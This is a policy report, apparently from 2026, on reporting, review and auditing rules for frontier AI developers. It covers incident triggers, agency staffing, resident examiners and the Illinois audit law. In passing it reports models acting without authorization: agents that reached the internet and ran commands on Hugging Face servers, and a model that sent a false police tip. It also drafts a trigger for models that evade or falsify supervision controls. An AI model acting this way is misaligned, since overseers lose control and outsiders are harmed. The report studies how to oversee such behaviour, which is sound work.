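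The task force's demand is broader but harder to apply, because "immediately" has no defined starting point. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police days later, in early October, but the police counted from the tip and complained of a delay of about two months. Congress has also not passed a law penalizing companies that ignore the demand.

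The White House's next announced deadlines are for other safeguards. On December 3, it said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The voluntary practices could still gain legal force in California, where the state's emergency office can accept federal incident rules in place of the state's own. Even a guidance document qualifies if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose to follow such a document would violate state law if it then failed to comply. The document would need firm reporting deadlines to serve this purpose, and Michael's process could supply them.

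### A sample trigger that includes near misses

A legislature could add a trigger like this to the existing state definition:

> A developer must report any event during training, testing, internal use or deployment in which its model (a) acts on a computer system without authorization from the model's operator, or (b) disables, evades or falsifies a control or record used to supervise it. The duty applies whether or not anyone was harmed, and regardless of what the model was told about its surroundings. If the event reached a system outside the company, the developer must file a short notice within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, and a full report within 30 days. The developer must list all other reportable events in a quarterly table.

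The trigger would cover all four events:

| Event | Part that applies | Wording that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | (a) and (b) | "Testing", because the main model was never released |
| Medicare portal | (a) | "Whether or not anyone was harmed" |
| Visa applications | (a) | "Acts on": anyone may open a public form, so "breaks into" would miss it |
| Claude models in outside systems | (a) | "Regardless of what the model was told": the models had instructions to attack, but not to attack real companies |

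The trigger would not cover an agent that visits a website during a task that allows it open internet access. A failed attempt at a blocked download would appear in the quarterly table only if the agent evaded a control while trying. Companies would probably argue most about authorization, because operators rarely write down every system an agent may use. Those arguments would at least give them a reason to write clearer limits before a test begins.

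Reporting rules need a separate clause for misuse by people. If someone gets weapons advice from a model and the police arrest them before they act, no model has crossed a boundary, and the company may never learn what the user intended.

In the Hugging Face case, the sample trigger would mainly have gained time. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The trigger would have required a short notice by early June, more than five weeks before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers.

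## Checking a submitted report and the government staff it takes

An early notice about OpenAI's agents would have helped only if an official had read it promptly and known what to ask. Planned reports also need a competent reader, and most of the work is comparing the report with the developer's test records.

In a hypothetical example, the developer of Model X reported that the model, with its safeguards off, answered 185 of 385 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. That is 48 percent, below the company's trigger of 55 percent.

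### Reviewing Model X in six steps

The reviewer first checks that the report is complete, which any careful person can do with the report and a checklist. For example, Model X's developer ran the main test on the September 14 version and released the model on October 1, so the reviewer would ask what changed in between.

Next, the reviewer matches each claim to its evidence. If the report gives a score of 185 correct answers out of 385, the logs should contain all 385 answers, each with its settings and the mark it received. A data analyst can recount the marks in an afternoon. A biologist then has to read some of the answers, because an automatic grader might have marked a correct temperature wrong for being in Fahrenheit.

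The third step is to question weak tests, which requires a reviewer who has run such tests before. Model X's score, for example, was still rising at $100 a question. Running the whole set at $1,000 a question could cost $385,000, so the reviewer might ask for a run on 100 questions chosen at random, which would cost up to $100,000.

The reviewer then repeats a sample of the test. An engineer gives Model X another 100 of the original questions under the original settings, which costs up to $10,000. The engineer needs the exact version the developer tested, with the safeguards off. Suppose the developer's logs show 48 correct answers on those questions and the agency gets 62, with 20 answers changing from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. If the model performed equally well in both runs, a split that uneven would happen only about once in 100 tries, so something probably differed between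 them.

To resolve the disagreement, the agency's engineer and the developer's engineer compare their logs for the same questions and discover that the web search tool had failed during much of the developer's run. The developer fixes the tool and repeats the whole test. Model X now answers 231 of 385 questions correctly, or 60 percent, which is above the trigger.

Finally, the agency records its decision and the reasons for it, along with what officials checked, what they could not check and any disagreement within the team. For Model X, the record would also set deadlines for a corrected report and for the safeguards that the company's framework requires above 55 percent. The next team can use this record when an updated model arrives, and a court can use it if the company later disputes what officials told it.

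The working days in this table are illustrative. They are for a team of three reviewing one risk area, such as biology, for one model.

| Step | Main skill | Access needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check completeness | Careful reading | The report | 1 |
| Match claims to evidence | Data analysis; biology or cybersecurity | Test logs and questions | 2 |
| Question weak tests | Experience of running evaluations | Logs, and staff who can answer | 2 |
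| Repeat a sample | Software engineering | Exact model version, safeguards off; computing power | 10 |
| Resolve disagreement | Evaluation, law | Both sets of logs | 3 |
| Record the decision | Clear writing, law | The full file | 2 |

Running the model safely is harder than paying for it. If the agency hosts a version without safeguards, it must protect the weights from theft as securely as the developer does. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can see the agency's questions and might train the next model on them, even by accident. Using the developer's servers is probably better for a small agency, provided the developer agrees in writing to keep the test traffic out of its training data.

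A California official who has only a public transparency report could complete the first step and part of the third. SB 53 does not entitle the official to the logs or the model, but the EU's AI Office can ask for both. Timing is also a problem in the states. A 20-day review of Model X that began with its release on October 1 would end in late October, after customers had used the model for four weeks.

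### How many people it takes

Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and the agency reviews three risk areas for each model. Each review takes three people 20 working days. The total, again as an illustration, is

6 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 3 = 4,320 person-days.

At 220 working days a year, that is about 20 full-time staff.

The agency could save effort by repeating tests in only one out of three reviews. The others would skip that ten-day fourth step but keep the rest.

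| Releases a year | Tests repeated in every review | Tests repeated in one review out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4,320 person-days (20 staff) | 2,880 person-days (13 staff) |
| 48 | 8,640 person-days (39 staff) | 5,760 person-days (26 staff) |

Repeating tests in a third of reviews cuts the work by a third, but doubling the number of releases still outweighs that saving.

The agency should choose some risk assessments for repeat testing at random and the rest because a score is close to a trigger. Random selection makes misreporting risky. If a developer misstates three of its twelve risk assessments in a year, and each has a one-in-three chance of a repeat test, the agency has about a 70 percent chance of retesting at least one of the three.

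An agency staffed for the annual average would also be short of people in busy months. If four developers released models at the same time, the agency would need 36 people to finish every review in 20 working days. A staff of 20 would take 36 working days, or about seven weeks. Developers often release models close together because they are competing, so the agency would need either spare staff or a rule for deciding which report to read first.

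The estimate leaves out managers, the engineers who maintain the test software, and the work of handling quarterly summaries and incident reports. Including these, an office would need perhaps 25 to 30 people. That is small for a government agency, but it would need to hire people whose skills the developers also want.

### Skill without power, and power without skill

No single government body in the table below has both a long record of testing frontier models and broad legal power over their developers.

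| Body | What it receives | Power to demand more | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | No express power in SB 53 | Disaster response; the act gives it no testing role |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus disclosure statements | Can write rules that require more reporting | A new office in a department that regulates cybersecurity |
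| Illinois's emergency management agency | The same, plus redacted outside audits | Outside auditors do the main checking, from 2028 | Emergency management |
| CAISI, part of NIST | Access to models under agreements with developers | Access depends on those agreements | Test guidance and model testing |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Access to models for up to 30 days, through the federal review | The review is voluntary | Classified cyber benchmark |
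| EU AI Office | Full model reports; serious incidents | The Commission can request information, access models and recall them | These powers date only from August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Access to models before release, by agreement | None | Testing since 2023 |

Britain's AISI has the skill to test frontier models but can't compel companies to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar organizations. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its early access to models has been under threat.

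The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November 18, reaches the same conclusion. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act when AISI judges its model more dangerous than the company does. If AISI had reviewed Model X and scored it at 62 percent, the developer could still have released it.

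The committee lists ten gaps in the British system. Several correspond to steps in the Model X review: no legal power to obtain a model, no independent verification of safety claims, no required evidence before release, and no power to halt deployment. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, with Parliament holding it to account and research institutions advising it. AISI would still supply the evidence, but ministers would have to defend the decision.

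A British access law would help only partly. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might respond by delaying its launch there. It is also unclear which body would hold the new power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them.

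New York has nearly the opposite problem, because its office can write rules but is new and has no record of testing frontier models. The office belongs to a department that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience should help with incident reports and the security of model weights, but it won't help much in judging a biology test. The final law also provides less access than the original RAISE Act, which, according to MultiState, would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol.

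In May 2026, NIST announced a task force from several agencies to test models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services, reports that several developers have agreements giving CAISI access before deployment, but it calls the government's efforts "ad hoc and inconsistent". It proposes that outside evaluators build and run the tests, a change it would profit from. Still, its description fits a system in which each developer negotiates its own terms.

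The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other body in the table, and a reviewer needs that knowledge to judge a cyber test. But Leicht warns in *Send Them In* that giving national security agencies too large a role would move power away from democratic oversight. The secret cyber threshold illustrates this risk. It would be sensible for the NSA to run classified tests and report the results to a civilian body that makes the decision.

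Giving legal power to a body that already has the expertise is quicker than building expertise in a body that has only the power. Parliament could pass an access law in a session, while a new office may need years to hire people and learn from its early mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation. The proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the institutions that would assess models. Most of those institutions do not yet exist.

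### Money, pay and shared work

New York will charge each large developer a pro rata share of the operating expenses of the office that oversees it, and the office can recover unpaid amounts. California's law has no such fee.

How the office divides its costs among developers matters a good deal to smaller companies. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and six developers split that equally, paying about $1.7 million each. That is 0.33 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and 0.003 percent for one with $50 billion. If the office instead charged in proportion to revenue, and the other five developers earned $50 billion each, the smaller company would pay about $20,000.

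A fee could make an agency reluctant to anger the companies that fund it, but a compulsory fee carries less of that risk than a gift, because a developer can't withdraw it after a bad review. Gifts can be large. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million of public money. The lab will work on detecting biological threats, so the conflict of interest is mild. But an agency that checks those companies' reports should buy its own computing power or receive it from companies that are legally required to provide it.

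The same announcement gave AISI an additional £120 million. Assuming each reviewer costs £150,000 a year, a team of 20 would cost £3 million a year, so the new money could pay for the team for 40 years. AISI has much more to do than review reports, but a lack of money clearly isn't what stops Britain from checking them.

Hiring staff is harder than securing funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI attracts leading technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. Britain's civil service has special arrangements for urgent and specialist recruitment, and AISI offers early access to unreleased models, which few other public employers can offer. A state office that only reads summaries would struggle to compete for the same people. Special pay would help, but interesting work may matter as much, which is another reason to let reviewers repeat tests.

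Secondments, in which a company or university lends an employee for a year or two, bring in current knowledge quickly, but the employees also bring loyalties to the organizations that lent them. The pool of experts is small, and people already move between government and outside employers, including several who worked on the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. An agency can't avoid conflicts of interest entirely, but it can bar people for two years from reviewing a former employer and prefer secondments from universities, nonprofits and other governments.

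Governments could also share the testing. If four governments each kept a full team of 20, they would need 80 people to review the same models. A joint team of 20, plus five people in each government to apply its own law, would total 40. The joint team could answer factual questions, such as how Model X scores with working web search, and each government would decide how to act on the answers.

Sharing needs legal work first, because a developer that gives its logs to one government may not have agreed to let another see them. A mistake by a joint team could also affect all four governments, so it would help if at least one of them repeated a few tests independently each year.

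### Examiners inside the companies

A reviewer in a government office sees only what a developer sends. An examiner stationed at the company could read the logs on the day a test ends, question the engineer who ran it, and see models the company never releases.

Dario Amodei has moved toward this idea in three essays. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposed testing along the lines of aviation safety, with the power to block or reverse a release if a model fails. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside examiners who have much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for a law and has since begun.

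*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation in November with five parts: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and a broader effort to pace the most advanced models. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the government could also block a training run or a release. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

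The waiting period would make a review like Model X's much more useful. Sixty days contain about 43 working days, enough for two rounds of a 20-day review before the model starts contributing to its successor. Under current state law, the review could begin months after the model started that work.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November proposal for a public hazard scale, also calls for resident examiners. The usual comparison is to banking, where government examiners work on site at the largest banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An independent monitor invited by a company has no such backing.

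This objection is right about the voluntary version. OpenAI, for example, could redact non-public information from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A government examiner would need a legal right to enter, read unredacted logs and report to the agency without the company's approval. Amodei's legislation could grant those rights. Anthropic's voluntary program is best seen as a trial of the working arrangements.

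Even with those rights, an examiner who works alongside a company's staff for three years may start to see problems as they do. Rotating examiners regularly reduces that risk, but some knowledge of the company is lost each time. Placing two examiners at each of six developers would take 12 of the 20 people in the staffing estimate, though they would speed up the steps that depend on logs. An agency with a small staff would probably do best to place examiners first at the companies that run the most capable unreleased models, and to have a separate team at the agency make the decisions.

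In OpenAI's case, a resident examiner who saw the first warning signs in late May could have asked about them every week until someone explained them.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and startups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb these "fixed costs", especially if they sell a single family of models. In his view, the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

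The arithmetic supports Sacks on fixed costs. Four reports a year at $1 million each would take 0.8 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, and less than 0.01 percent from one that earns $50 billion. A large company could therefore welcome a rule that barely affects it but slows a smaller rival. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, is also suspicious of Amodei's motives and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while it leads the race.

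VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them, customize them and remove their safeguards. That is a good reason not to exempt a model just because its developer is small, but it doesn't show that every small model needs a million-dollar review.

A better answer to Sacks is that the existing reporting laws already leave out the businesses he has in mind. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, companies that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, so a bank that adapts a model for its call center files nothing. His charge would be much stronger against a federal law that required the same testing for every custom model. Letting smaller developers file a short notice and setting fees in proportion to revenue would address most of the remaining concern.

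Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). People harmed by a product would sue its maker, and the prospect of damages would make companies careful. The EU's strict liability rules take effect on December 9. An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to predict which test matters. But lawsuits come only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Plaintiffs also need evidence, and a checked report with preserved logs is some of the best they could get.

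### When the agency disagrees

An agency that still disagrees with a developer after comparing logs should first ask again in writing, with a deadline. A precise question, such as "What is the score on these 100 questions with web search working?", is harder to evade than a request for more information. The EU's AI Office can demand an answer, and New York's office could probably write a rule that requires one. California's office can ask, but SB 53 doesn't oblige the developer to reply.

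The next option is to publish the disagreement. The confidentiality rules in the state laws cover incident reports and internal-use summaries, so an official could still comment on a public transparency report. A statement that the agency got 62 correct answers where the developer got 48 would give customers and investors a reason to ask questions. It could also unfairly harm the developer if the agency's setup was at fault. The agency should show the developer its findings first, allow perhaps ten days for a response, and publish the response with the findings.

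Penalties for false statements may not apply to honest mistakes. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer of Model X did not know that its search tool had failed. Once the agency had shown it the logs, the company would find it much harder to claim good faith if it kept advertising the 48 percent score. Even an agency that can't impose a fine can therefore strengthen a later case by documenting what it told the developer.

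The company's own framework may provide more leverage. If it promises extra safeguards above a score of 55 percent, the corrected score of 60 percent means the company must add them or break its framework, which is a violation of the law for a large developer. In New York, as in California, the attorney general would have to bring the case. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act gives private citizens no right to sue. The maximum fines are a tenth of those in the original act, and the publicity would probably cost a company with billions in revenue more than the fine.

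Of the reporting laws in force, only the EU's rules let officials restrict a model because they disagree with its developer's assessment. Amodei's plan would give the American government a similar power, and the Commons committee lists the lack of one as one of Britain's ten gaps. Officials should need more evidence to restrict a model than to request information, because blocking a harmless model deprives people of a useful product. A temporary hold would limit the damage from a mistake. The agency could stop a release for 30 days and explain why, and the hold would end automatically unless a different official had reviewed the evidence and agreed to extend it.

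For open-weight models, the agency would have to act before release. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the agency can order the company to withdraw it, and the service can stop the same day. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, a recall order applies only to the developer. If Model X were open-weight, a corrected score in late October would come four weeks too late.

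## Choosing and supervising outside auditors

A government that can't hire enough reviewers can require developers to pay outside auditors to check them. Illinois will require this from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. But people use the word "audit" for three different jobs, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

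### Three jobs called an audit

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised in its own framework. An evidence audit checks whether the company's tests support its safety claims. A fresh evaluation tests the model again without relying on the company's results.

Suppose the developer of Model X promised to release a model only if attackers got past its biology filter in no more than 3 percent of at least 300 attempts. Its testers made 300 attempts, of which 6 (2 percent) succeeded. The release committee approved the model three days before launch. A compliance auditor checks the dated records against the promise and finds that the company kept it.

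An evidence auditor finds in the logs that the testers wrote only 30 different attack prompts and ran each one ten times. All six successes came from one prompt. With 1 attack method in 30 working and so few tried, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent. The successful prompt worked in six of its ten tries, so an attacker who found it would usually need only one or two attempts. The company fails the evidence audit because the number it reported, though accurate, doesn't support its claim.

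A fresh evaluator would write new attacks, and might also test for dangers that the company's framework never mentions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much time and access the auditor gets. The lowest takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor sees a little non-public information and can query several versions of the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. The next level takes at least months. Auditors read samples of the training and testing logs, internal decision records and information on past incidents. They also interview staff and can switch off the model's safeguards. An auditor at the lowest level would probably miss Model X's repeated prompts unless the company volunteered the logs, so "no problems found" means little unless readers know the level of the audit.

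### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The duty applies to large frontier developers from January 1, 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins.

DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. That section also covers transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban gives auditors a reason to examine evidence, because they would have to look at the tests behind a statement about Model X's filter to judge whether it is misleading. A less thorough auditor could still stop after confirming that the right documents exist. The law doesn't require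 a new evaluation. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have, because the incident-reporting duty is in a different section.

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read those materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model, so an auditor who wants either should put it in the contract.

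The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, which helps readers judge how thorough the audit was. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security, so the company being audited initially decides which findings the state can read.

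The act also sets no date for finishing the audit. A company must retain an auditor every year, but the 30 days begin only when the auditor delivers the report. The first published reports may well appear in 2029.

Illinois defines independence narrowly. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A firm that designed the company's safeguards last year and has already been paid could arguably audit them this year. The audit report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but disclosing a conflict wouldn't disqualify them.

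The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No agency certifies this competence in advance. A company that hires no auditor faces the act's usual civil penalties, but the act has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

New York dropped an audit requirement that had been in its earlier legislation. Cooley confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits but doesn't explain New York's change. When New York lawmakers later rewrote the RAISE Act, they had little reason to restore the requirement because they were matching California's law, and California legislators had already removed audits from it to address opponents' concerns. This suggests that politics mattered more than any finding that audits don't work, though it doesn't prove why New York dropped its requirement.

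### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House's December statement lists Elon Musk's company as SpaceX.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

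The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The outside auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). A control can operate as intended and still be too weak. Model X's filter might pass that test, because the company intended it to block 97 percent of attempts and, by the company's own count, it did.

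On December 3, the White House announced dates for these promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

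The order of these dates is awkward because the auditor arrives a month before the standards exist. The company might ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own advice. The White House also described the job differently in a December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It said the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than assessing whether controls work as intended. A company could write a contract for either job and claim it had kept its promise.

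As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive no findings until 2028. At the pace *Frontier AI Auditing* describes, a limited audit that began in February could finish by spring, and a more extensive one would probably take until at least the summer. A June 30 deadline for a first limited report would therefore be realistic.

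*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) notes that the accord also doesn't define who can serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules requiring it, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The reports go to a committee of the audited company's own board, and the accord states no duty to give them to the public or an agency. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

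The accord probably can't replace Illinois's audit either. Illinois will accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own only if they also require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the accord is not legally binding.

### Two older systems and how they failed

The Enron case shows the risk of letting an auditor do other business with its client. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. The act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, required the partner in charge to rotate off the audit after five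 years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline audit firms.

Those reforms left the company paying its own auditor, and serious failures continued. The oversight board found that in about 40 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately reviews many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In Germany, the accounting firm EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. An auditor of an AI developer would make a similar mistake by accepting the developer's summary of its test logs without opening the logs.

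Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a cloud company that wants to sell to federal agencies normally hires an accredited assessor to test its security against a standard list of controls. A government agency, not the assessor, then decides whether to authorize the service. Officials can use the accreditation system to stop relying on a bad assessor.

FedRAMP's best-known failing is delay. Approvals have often taken a year or more, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the program. Approval also doesn't guarantee security. In 2023, hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's cloud, although Microsoft's services had FedRAMP authorizations.

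| Question | Illinois | White House Accord | US financial auditing | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit? | A firm with "demonstrated competence" | Not defined | Registered accounting firms | Accredited assessors |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Independent directors of the company | The cloud company |
| Who pays? | The developer | Not stated | The company | The cloud company |
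| Who can discipline the auditor? | Nobody named | Nobody named | The oversight board and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The accreditation body and FedRAMP |
| Who acts on the result? | The attorney general can sue over violations | A committee of the board | Investors and regulators | The agency buying the service |

Copying either system whole would cause problems for AI. FedRAMP assessors work through several hundred agreed controls, while an AI auditor has no comparable list for judging a biology test. A year-long approval would also outlast many models. But both systems have someone who checks the auditors, and Illinois and the accord do not.

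### Who picks, who pays and for how long

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

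The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a safety test, and inspectors can repeat the measurement cheaply. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors' incentives can change what they report.

An American state could copy most of this. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign each developer an auditor from an approved list. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a rival, but could not choose the replacement. If the state won't assign auditors, the developer's independent board committee should pick one, because executives who want to release a model have the strongest reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

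Price competition makes the problem worse when rules are loose. Suppose one firm offers a $4 million audit that includes the test logs, and another offers a $400,000 review of company documents. Either would let the developer say it has hired an auditor. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Sullivan, like Desai, has a business interest in stricter rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

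Auditors, like resident examiners, can grow too comfortable with a company they have worked with for years. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a precedent, requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. An audit firm may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell that platform related services in the year before or after an audit. The ban on related services would suit AI well. A strict limit on how long a firm may serve is harder to apply while so few firms are qualified, so a supervisor could start by rotating the lead auditor every three to five years.

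The supervisor should also guarantee auditors a minimum of access by law: complete logs for a sample of tests that the auditor chooses, the exact model the company released, a version of it with the safeguards off, and interviews with the people who ran the tests. With less, an auditor can confirm little more than compliance. If a company refuses a request, the auditor should have to say so in the published report.

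Somebody then has to accredit the auditors and check their work. NIST could probably set the accreditation criteria, since it already writes guidance on testing, and a state could require auditors to be accredited under them. The supervisor could randomly select one audit in five, repeat part of it, and suspend the firm if it had missed something a careful auditor would have found. These checks matter more than accreditation because a firm with excellent credentials can still do hasty work.

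Companies will worry about what an honest audit reveals. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A developer could therefore ask for a narrow scope or vague wording. A supervisor can prevent much of this by fixing the scope and required contents in advance, which leaves the company and auditor less to negotiate.

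### Three kinds of auditor

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centers to assess frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Outside organizations run these centers for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The centers also already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. The federation names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a national security center run by the nonprofit MITRE. Agency officials with security clearances would make the final decision, as in FedRAMP.

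This is a strong proposal for classified cyber tests, which few private firms could run. It is less suited to auditing the evidence for a biology claim, because the federation's case rests mostly on the centers' cyber work. The centers would also be independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which buys AI from some of those companies and wants capable models. The federation acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts.

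Desai prefers private assessors that meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, explain their methods and face independent quality review. Firms like Schellman know how to check a company's promises against its records and document what they find. Desai acknowledges that this isn't enough, since judging how a model behaves takes technical evaluators, and being skilled at either auditing or technical evaluation doesn't automatically qualify someone to do both. A recent product from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But experience with business software agents wouldn't by itself prepare an auditor to judge whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen.

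Nonprofit evaluators have more of that technical skill. METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack is probably the closest public example of an outside group examining a frontier developer's internal records. A nonprofit that relies on grants doesn't need the developer's fee, but it still needs the developer's permission to enter, and its donors may have their own views. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of AI safety work. An evaluator that half of Congress distrusts will struggle to settle a dispute, even if its test results are correct. Publishing evaluators' donors, methods and logs would help more than arguing about their motives.

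No official register lists the organizations that could do this work, and their number depends on the type of audit. Dozens of accounting and security firms could probably carry out a compliance audit. Probably no more than about a dozen independent groups have tested frontier models for leading developers, and many of them specialize. Apollo Research, for example, studies deceptive behavior, while SecureBio works on biology. Fewer still have the staff for an evidence audit that covers all of biology, hacking and loss of control. The British and American government institutes have relevant skills, but they aren't auditors for hire.

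Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of available auditors. If a developer has already paid five of twelve groups to design or run its safety tests, only seven could audit those tests without checking their own work. Having an accredited firm lead each audit, with specialists from two or three evaluators, would make better use of scarce experts than requiring each auditor to have every skill.

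Timing also affects how many people the system needs. Suppose each of the six companies in the accord needs a team of eight for four months. If the audits are spread evenly over a year, 16 full-time people can do them all. If all six start in the same month, as the shared December deadline encourages, the system needs 48. A supervisor could avoid this by staggering the companies' audit dates.

### Can employees talk to the auditor?

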